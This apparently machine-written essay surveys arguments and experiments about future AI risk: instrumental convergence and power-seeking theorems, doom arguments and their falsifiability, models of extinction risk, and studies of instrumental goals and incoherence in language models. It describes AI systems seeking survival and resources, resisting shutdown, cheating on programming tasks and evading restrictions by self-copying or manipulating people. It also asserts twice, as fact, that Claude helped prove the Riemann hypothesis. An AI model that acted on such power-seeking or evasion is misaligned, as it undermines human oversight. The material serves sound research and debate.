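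The story of the bear was meant to show how much a system could learn from text, but the reasoning went wrong. People write a great deal about bears and sticks, and what they write depends on what bears and sticks are like. Bender and Koller could not determine by reasoning alone how much a system could learn about bears and sticks from that text.

### Deutsch on what computers can imitate

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argued in an essay called *Creative Blocks* (2012) that a machine that thinks as people do must be possible:

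1. With the right program and enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object as closely as we like.
2. The brain is a physical object.
3. So there is a program that would make a computer do whatever the brain does, including think.

Deutsch had argued for the first premise in 1985 on the basis of quantum theory. The argument is therefore not a priori, and new physics could defeat it. The mathematician Roger Penrose thinks the brain depends on physical processes that no computer can imitate. Few physicists or neuroscientists agree with him, but nobody can prove him wrong by logic alone.

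The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection, that imitating a thing does not produce it. A simulated storm, for example, does not make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and a simulated chess player can beat a person. Searle's point may matter for whether a machine would be conscious, but it matters much less for which problems the machine could solve.

Deutsch's conclusion is a pure existential statement, like the claim about the healing formula, so no failure to build such a machine could refute it. He thought that researchers had made no progress towards one in sixty years, which he blamed on the lack of a good philosophical theory of how people create new explanations. Unlike the claim about the healing formula, his conclusion is supported by an argument from well-tested physics and by human brains, which show that *some* physical object can think.

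The argument's weak point is the phrase "enough time and memory". The argument doesn't rule out that the program would take longer than the age of the universe to answer a question, or that nobody would ever find it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking may be a form of computation, but quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

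### A theorem about learning to be human

Van Rooij and colleagues present a proof that nobody can build a human-like mind in practice by training a machine on examples. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves as a person might slightly more often than random choice would.

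Doing "slightly" better than chance sounds very easy because the required margin is so small. If a situation takes *n* binary digits to describe, beating chance by 1/*n*², or by 1 divided by some higher fixed power of *n*, is enough. For situations that take 1,000 digits to describe, 1/*n*² is one in a million.

The proof compares her task with another problem. Someone has a supply of examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. They must decide which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of planning a party under rules that each mention three guests.

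If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it repeatedly on these examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program did better than guessing, the first possibility would be true, and otherwise the second. This would quickly solve a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution. So Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that anything engineers build in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that present systems are only "decoys". The main difficulty is whether the theorem applies to human behaviour. The inference also assumes that 3-SAT and related problems have no fast solution, which nobody has proved.

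Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof does not show this, because it only rules out a fast method that can learn from *any* examples a computer could quickly generate. Ingenia only needs a method that can learn from examples of human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves.

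Guerzhoy shows that something has gone wrong in the proof by applying it to pictures instead of human behaviour, with each picture labelled as darker or lighter than a medium grey. The same proof would show that no fast method can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones, which is plainly false. Similarly, 3-SAT is hard in general, but planning a party is easy if each rule mentions only two guests.

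Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real task must be even harder than Ingenia's, because real data are incomplete and full of errors. Guerzhoy replies that they made Ingenia's task easier in those respects but harder in another, by letting the examples follow any pattern.

One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption designed so that nobody can work out the rule from the results. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for this, and that the task may become much easier if the data include their intermediate steps. What a learner starts with also matters, because no method does well in every possible situation, as the no-free-lunch theorems show, but a method can still suit a particular subject. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour is hard to learn, not that he has shown it to be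 easy.

His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues also say the theorem fits what people observe, since AI systems seem human-like only until researchers test them rigorously. But they add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If they respond that way to every such finding, no test result could show that the theorem does not apply.

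An earlier argument had a similar gap. In a 1973 report on AI, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote that a "combinatorial explosion" had disappointed hopes for machines that prove theorems. The number of combinations to search grows so quickly that faster computers hardly help. According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), such observations contributed to the first "AI winter", when interest and funding collapsed. Lighthill was right that searching every combination is hopeless. But the theorems that mathematicians care about are not a random sample of all theorems, and Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis shows that a machine can find very hard proofs without such a search.

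### Do most goals lead to the same behaviour?

Some claims about future machines are about what most of them would do. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would have reasons to do many of the same things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*. Whatever a machine ultimately wants, he argued, it is more likely to get it if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires resources. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis. (The actual proof required less than that.)

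Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, describes how Bostrom uses this idea to argue that advanced AI could easily destroy humanity. The first machine much more intelligent than people might be powerful enough to decide the future. Its goals need not be good, because almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. Whatever its goals, it would probably try to acquire resources, including those people need to live.

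*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that makes part of this precise. Suppose a machine can turn left, where someone switches it off for good, or right, where it can choose one of three outcomes, A, B or C. Its goal gives being switched off, A, B and C different scores from 1 to 4, and it always aims for the highest. Of the 24 ways to assign the scores, 6 give the highest to being switched off and 18 give it to A, B or C, so turning right is best in three quarters of them.

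We can also see this without listing all the cases. In any assignment where "off" has the highest score, swapping its score with A's makes it best to turn right. Every assignment that favours left can be paired in this way with a different one that favours right, so those that favour left can never be in the majority. Turner and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works whenever the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of scoring these situations therefore favour survival, even if they are nothing like the game's own rules.

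This is a theorem, but "most" depends on how we count. If A, B and C differ only in where the machine ends up standing, we might treat them as a single outcome, and then random scores would favour each side equally often. The principle of indifference also depended on how we count outcomes. Besides, engineers don't choose goals by shuffling scores, and one who wants to be able to switch her machine off will try to give it a goal that allows this. Turner and colleagues recognise that some assignments are more likely than others in practice, but warn that it may be hard to specify a goal that avoids the problem. Their theorem is also about machines that always make the best possible choice, which real systems rarely do.

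In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes an objection that does not depend on how we count. Something that would be useful to have may not be worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop on the way to invent new technology.

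Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that a machine's desires are random. In a single choice between two acts, such a machine is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would end its existence. When the machine has more options or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. It is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or intelligence.

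In the example with four outcomes, the machine usually turns right because it will have more choices there. But the bias against leaving things to chance can have the opposite effect. Suppose each of the three plans on the right leads at random to one of four outcomes of its own. The average of four random scores is usually less extreme than a single score, so each of these plans is less likely to be the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that turning right is best falls from 75% to about 65%. With two certain outcomes on the left instead of one, the chance falls towards 25% as the plans on the right become more and more uncertain, even though there are still more plans on the right. Discussing such cases, Gallow says he has no idea which bias will be stronger in a particular decision.

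Even the bias towards preserving desires is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a machine that gives up a goal is not irrational, because it no longer has that goal and so does not fail to do what the goal requires.

Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. This seems right if goals are random, but he doubts that they would be, because training a machine for a task probably makes it more likely to have that task as a goal. Training could make the danger smaller or larger than it would be if goals were random. Counting possible goals cannot show which, but experiments on current models can provide some evidence.

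### Prophecies with a date

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This had not happened by 1968, though IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In the same paper, in a passage that van Rooij and colleagues quote, they wrote that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". They gave no date for this second prediction, so nobody could have shown that it was wrong.

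Dated predictions are easy to test, but Popper doubted that anyone could have good grounds for making them about history. He distinguished *conditional predictions*, which say that if one thing happens, another will follow, from *prophecies*, which simply say that something will happen. Scientific laws usually provide conditional predictions. Astronomers can also prophesy eclipses, because they know the positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth as well as the laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought this was possible only because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions, whereas human societies are neither isolated nor repetitive.

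He also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can end when the conditions behind it change. Thorstad (2024) mentions a famous example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and found that it would reach infinity in 2026. Their title gave the date as Friday 13 November, on the condition that the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. When the day came, there were a little over 8 billion people. The claim was false as a prophecy but not as a conditional prediction, because growth had slowed long before.

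Thorstad makes a similar point about predictions that machines will improve themselves faster and faster. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18. The calculation is correct, but it does not show that growth will continue like this. Even a steady trend can depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. The power of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 it took about eighteen times as much research to keep this up as it had in 1971. Anyone who extended the trend was assuming that companies would keep spending more on research.

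Popper's best-known argument against prophecy is about knowledge:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover in the future.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history scientifically.

The second premise is very plausible if it is about predicting the *content* of a discovery. Someone who could have stated the equations of general relativity in 1900 would have made Einstein's discovery rather than predicted it. If a new AI system depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, nobody can now describe exactly how it will work.

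But people can predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. A teacher can be confident that someone in her class will solve a puzzle by Friday, even if she has not solved it herself. Someone who bet in 2025 that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis within two years did not need to know the proof. The argument is also compatible with estimates of how likely something is, and with predictions that require no new ideas, such as roughly how many people will be 40 years old in 2050 or what engineers can build with existing methods.

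Richard Hudelson objected in 1980 that Popper had not ruled out laws of social development or shown that they are unknowable. If such laws exist, they might let people predict some features of society without knowing every future discovery. But any such prediction would have to rest on a law, and Popper was right that a trend in past data is not a law. Someone who predicts human-level AI by a certain year needs a reason to think that the trend will last that long, and that either no new idea is needed or someone will probably find it in time.

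## How claims about future systems can be tested

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. They argue that current training methods would give such a machine strange goals that nobody intended, and that it would kill everyone while pursuing them. No such machine exists, so critics have asked what could count against this argument.

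### The charge that nothing could refute the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about hostile superintelligence can't be tested. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about today's systems, so that people can check it before relying on it. They say Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and claimed after each surprise that their theory had allowed for it.

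Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly answer shows little about what the system would do if it had more power. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could dismiss anyone's good behaviour in this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or trying to poison everyone, but nobody seriously suspects poison without specific evidence.

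Hume's philosophy supports a similar complaint. What a superintelligence would do is a question about causes and effects, and Hume thought that reasoning alone could not answer such questions. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume also warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together". If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. (Long arguments that AI will be safe have the same weakness, and a conclusion may still be true if one argument for it fails.)

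### Who has to prove what?

The claim in the book's title is falsifiable by Popper's standard, because a superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. But the test would come too late to be useful.

Barnett and colleagues also say that, on the most natural reading of the theory, people should often catch today's AI systems plotting against them, and that this hardly ever happens. If so, the theory has failed a test, which means it is falsifiable. Their complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable is consistent with this one only if the two apply to different versions of the theory, one that makes false predictions and one that makes none.

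Yudkowsky has answered that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. People know that an ice cube dropped into hot tea will melt, even though they can't predict how each molecule will move. This is a fair point about prediction in general, but people are sure about the ice because they have often watched ice melt and because the physics of heat has passed many other tests. Barnett and colleagues can accept the example and still ask for the same kind of support for a theory of what training does to machines.

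In the discussion under Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader objected that a good argument is a reason to believe its conclusion even without an experiment. That is true if people have reason to believe the premises, but here the premises include claims about how machines learn. Another reader denied that Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit badly chosen rewards. By 1998, researchers had described a program that rode a simulated bicycle in circles because they rewarded it for steering towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away. Such behaviour is still evidence that training can go wrong, but it does little to support Yudkowsky's theory over others that predict the same thing.

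Barnett and colleagues also make an untested prediction, that developers will keep making AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes. They point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But none of these systems could have overpowered its makers, so this record does not settle what would happen with one that could.

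In 2017, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström described how either side in a debate about superintelligence can claim that the other has to prove its case. He considered two hypotheses, that superintelligence is too hard for people to build by 2100 and that it is within their reach. Someone who prefers the first can compare it to "all swans are white" and insist on it until somebody builds a superintelligence. Someone who prefers the second can argue that if the task is too hard, there must be a provable obstacle, and insist on that hypothesis until somebody finds one. Häggström called this habit "vulgopopperianism" and thought that neither side was entitled to it. People have to compare the evidence for both hypotheses, which need not be equally likely.

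### Dangers that nobody should test directly

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should directly test the claim that AI would cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it is false. Even gathering indirect evidence may require building more powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is one.

Physicists faced this problem in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread. Hans Bethe and others calculated that this would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument by comparing the energy that fusion would add to the hot air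 with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Even when they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses, the loss was larger than the gain at every temperature. It was still about 1.6 times the gain at the worst temperature, which no bomb then planned could produce.

The second case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if it did not. The Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic rays with even more energy, but this was not enough to rule out the danger. Black holes made by cosmic rays would move so fast that they might pass straight through the planet, whereas some of the collider's might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano looked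 instead at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. If such black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

In both cases physicists could break the danger down into processes they understood well enough to calculate. They could show that the outcome was safe even with pessimistic values, so they did not need exact ones. For the collider, similar collisions had already occurred in nature.

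Such calculations can still go wrong if they leave something out. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to have the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because a form of lithium they had assumed would hardly react added greatly to the explosion.

When a colleague compared worries about AI to the fear of black holes, Häggström replied that nobody had written a paper on AI comparable to Giddings and Mangano's. This still seems to be true. Researchers have no well-tested theory for predicting which goals a training method will produce, so they cannot assume a pessimistic value and calculate the result. Unlike a black hole, a capable machine might also look for ways around a safeguard.

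There is also no obvious counterpart to the old stars. Yudkowsky and Soares offer human evolution as one, since it selected people for having children but left them with many other desires. This is only one case, and Barnett and colleagues think it is a poor comparison because evolution can change only genes, while training directly adjusts all the connections in an artificial network.

For a particular system, developers can sometimes make an argument closer to the physicists'. If every known route to a catastrophe requires an ability that the system lacks, they have good reason to think it is safe. That reason does not apply to a later system that has the ability.

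### What a model of the risk would have to include

If nobody can run an experiment, researchers may still be able to study a simplified model. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate what this requires with a rocket that Alice has built and expects to land on the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss because it is pointed directly at the Moon, which will have moved by the time the rocket arrives.

A model can test Bob's argument without being accurate, but it has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement, the length of the journey and the Moon's size, which Bob forgot to mention. The Moon moves at about a kilometre per second and has a radius of about 1,740 kilometres. If we ignore gravity, a rocket aimed at the Moon's centre at launch will still hit it if the journey takes less than about 29 minutes.

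They then apply this method to an argument about AI. The conclusion is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want, because ideas like "happiness" are too hard to define.
2. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
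3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their surroundings to survive.
4. Restrictions would not stop a sufficiently powerful machine. It could work through people, copy itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something that nobody had foreseen.

Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this argument is correct. They ask what a model would need in order to test it.

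| Step | What the model must include | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human concerns that are not basic parts of the model | A game with two moves called "help" and "harm" |
| 2 | Surroundings that the machine can alter or take apart | A virtual meeting place with fixed furniture |
| 3 | An outcome that stands for human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is that a boat crashes |
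| 4 | At least one of the four ways around restrictions | A copy of the Earth built in the video game *Minecraft* |

The people who build the model must also have tried to make it resemble reality. To prove anything with it, experts must be able to work out the machine's best strategy. The real world meets every condition except this last one, while simple games usually meet it but fail several others. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues fear that any model meeting the first five will be too complicated to solve. If experiments are also too dangerous, the risk might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

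This is a good reason not to expect a proof of the whole argument, but there can still be evidence for it. Kovarik and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might split the question into smaller ones. The physicists of the 1940s did not model the whole atmosphere either. The bicycle program illustrates the first step, and researchers can study some of the others in present systems. The fourth step is the hardest to study this way, because a restriction that holds against a weak machine may fail against a stronger one.

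### When good behaviour is evidence

A probability calculation can show what people learn from the good behaviour of today's systems. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether current training methods are safe, meaning that they will still produce well-behaved systems when the systems are far more powerful. Before testing, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the methods are safe. She then gives a present system a demanding test, which it has a 99% chance of passing if they are. How much she learns from the result depends on how likely the system is to pass if the methods are *unsafe*.

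| Chance that the system passes if the methods are unsafe | Probability that they are safe, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, because the fault already shows | 83% | 1% |
| 90%, because the fault seldom shows | 52% | 9% |
| 99%, because the fault appears only in powerful systems | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, good behaviour is strong evidence of safety. In the second row it is weak evidence, but ten passes would raise the probability to 72% if each test checks for something new. In the last row, even a million passes would make no difference, just as emeralds found before 2100 cannot show whether all emeralds are green or grue.

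Yudkowsky and Soares call good behaviour weak evidence, but they also cite bad behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks, in support of their view. These positions can be consistent, because a failure can change the probability much more than a pass does, as in the second row. But they cannot also hold that good behaviour is no evidence at all. If a pass is equally likely whether or not the methods are safe, then so is a failure, and neither result is evidence about whether the methods are safe.

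When a colleague brings cookies, the gesture is almost no evidence that they are safe, because a poisoner would bring cookies too. People trust the colleague because they have known many colleagues and hardly any poisoners, so their prior probability of poison is tiny. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right about the cookies, but their example does not establish what prior to use for machines unlike any that people have met.

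Researchers can estimate the figure in the first column, and so which row they are in, by deliberately training a fault into a small model and measuring how often a test detects it. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely that fault resembles the one they fear.

### Does training by reward produce instrumental goals?

Some recent experiments test predictions that people first made by reasoning alone. One such prediction is that machines with very different goals will tend to seek survival and resources. This suggests that a language model might seek them more as developers train it to achieve goals. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this change in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training.

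The model first learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. In the last stage, a program rewarded it for answers the program could check, such as solutions to math problems. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 tasks to 16 copies of the model from different stages of training. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed signs of goals such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of itself or deceiving people. As a check, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the responses.

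| Stage of training | Responses with signs of such goals | How often the two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25% | 75% |
| After learning preferences | 38% | 64% |
| 200 steps into training by reward | 46% | 55% |
| 600 steps into training by reward | 32% | 70% |
| End of training | 12% | 88% |

The rate rose at first, but by the end of training it was less than half its level after imitation. Between those two points, 13 tasks stopped producing such responses and 3 started to. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a drop at least this lopsided would happen about 1% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% to 22%, but Alparslan and colleagues tested only the two endpoints, so they do not know whether it rose in between.

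These results are evidence against the simple prediction that more reward-based training always makes such goals more common. They are much weaker evidence against the general argument about goals, because a model gains little from resources or survival when its reward depends only on solving a mathematical problem.

The tasks also measure what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do. One task instructs the model to organise a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend and to include any steps that people might not notice, so a model that mentions secret steps is partly following instructions. The figures for the middle of training are the least reliable, because the judges agreed on little more than half of the responses at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). Training by reward often makes models reason at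 greater length, so some of the later responses may have stopped before the model reached its plan.

### Do more capable models fail less coherently?

The second prediction, from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), is that very intelligent machines might be "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour, as he said people are. This goes against the usual picture of a superintelligence that pursues one wrong goal with great efficiency. His evidence was a survey in which one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This shows how people think of intelligence, but it is weak evidence about machines.

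Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging the attempts, and *variance* measures how much the attempts differ from each other. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too much has only bias, while one equally likely to read 2 kg too much or too little has only variance.

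*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a scale is equally likely to read 1 kg or 3 kg too much. Its average squared error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. The bias is 2 kg, which contributes 2² = 4, and the variance contributes the other 1, so the error-incoherence is 20%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. In all of these, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because models think longer about hard questions, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were less consistent.

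Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were only as consistent as smaller ones, or slightly less so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (error that differs from run to run). Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

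In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critic writing as RobertM objects that in most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or improved as models got larger. He adds that error-incoherence is a share of the error, so it does not show how large the error is. A model that almost never fails can have very high error-incoherence if its few failures are random, while a rock, which always does the same thing, has none. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that the name "coherence" had been confusing and that they had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence.

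*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer attempts vary more. For many questions, a short line of reasoning can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible. The longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever the model was like.

The link between longer reasoning and inconsistent errors is the most solid of these findings, though its cause is uncertain. It gives some reason to expect accidents when AI systems work on long tasks. It is weak evidence that a machine won't pursue a wrong goal, because the measure compares separate attempts at a task, and a machine could choose a different plan each time and still carry out each one very effectively. Most of the tasks also had a correct answer that the models had no reason to avoid, so the results could not show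 whether a model would pursue a goal of its own.

### Trends and thought experiments

Neither experiment shows how much weight to give results from present systems when they conflict with an argument about future ones. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed this question in the essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022). He contrasted engineers, who start from the problems of current systems, with people who use thought experiments about extremely advanced ones.

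Steinhardt thought that engineers' own experience should make them take thought experiments more seriously. They have often seen new abilities appear as systems get larger, which is a reason to expect more surprises. He compared this to uranium, which does nothing remarkable in small amounts but starts a chain reaction when enough of it is in one place. He also thought that people who rely on thought experiments underrate real experiments, whose results often apply to later systems more widely than one might expect.

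The first nuclear reactor also shows how reasoning and experiment can work together. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942, layer by layer. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew and used the trend to predict, almost exactly, how many layers would start a chain reaction. The pile's temperature alone would have given no warning. Fermi knew what to measure because he had a theory of how chain reactions start. Researchers do not yet have such a good theory for AI, but they can at least use arguments about future systems to help decide what to measure in present ones.

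### A procedure for testing

People can use the same approach to test many claims about future systems, such as the claim that rewarding AI systems for results will make them more likely to seek resources they do not need.

1. State the form of the claim. This one compares systems that have had such training with systems that have not, so a fair comparison could count against it. "Some future system will seek resources" would be a pure existential statement, which no test could refute.
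2. List the premises, including those that connect present systems with future ones. Here, the training must reward results that extra resources help to achieve, the system must learn to seek resources, it must carry this habit over to tasks that do not need them, and the habit must survive as the system becomes more capable.
3. Find out which premises people can observe now. Developers can check the first by looking at how they train the system, and the second and third by experiment. They can check the last only for the systems they already have.
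4. Decide in advance what would count against the claim. Researchers could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that extra resources help only one of them to earn rewards. They might predict that this copy will take unnecessary resources at least 10 percentage points more often in new tasks. They should also ask people who reject the claim what *they* expect, since a result that both sides predict will not help to decide between them.
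5. Repeat the test on each new generation of systems, and publish a prediction every time before looking at the result. If the prediction fails, anyone who wants to save the claim by changing a premise should say what the new version predicts for the next generation.

The last step is to record how well predictions carry over from one generation of systems to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a record will help little at the decisive moment, because developers can test their methods only on machines too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on a machine that could. Barnett and colleagues answer that there are many stages in between. They expect AI systems to pass through stages where the systems, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and where people can find and correct mistakes.

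Successful predictions about earlier systems are evidence about the next one, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on how much the systems differ. A long record of such predictions is good evidence if each system is only slightly more capable than the one before. It is much weaker evidence if abilities jump, or if a system behaves differently once it has the power to resist correction.
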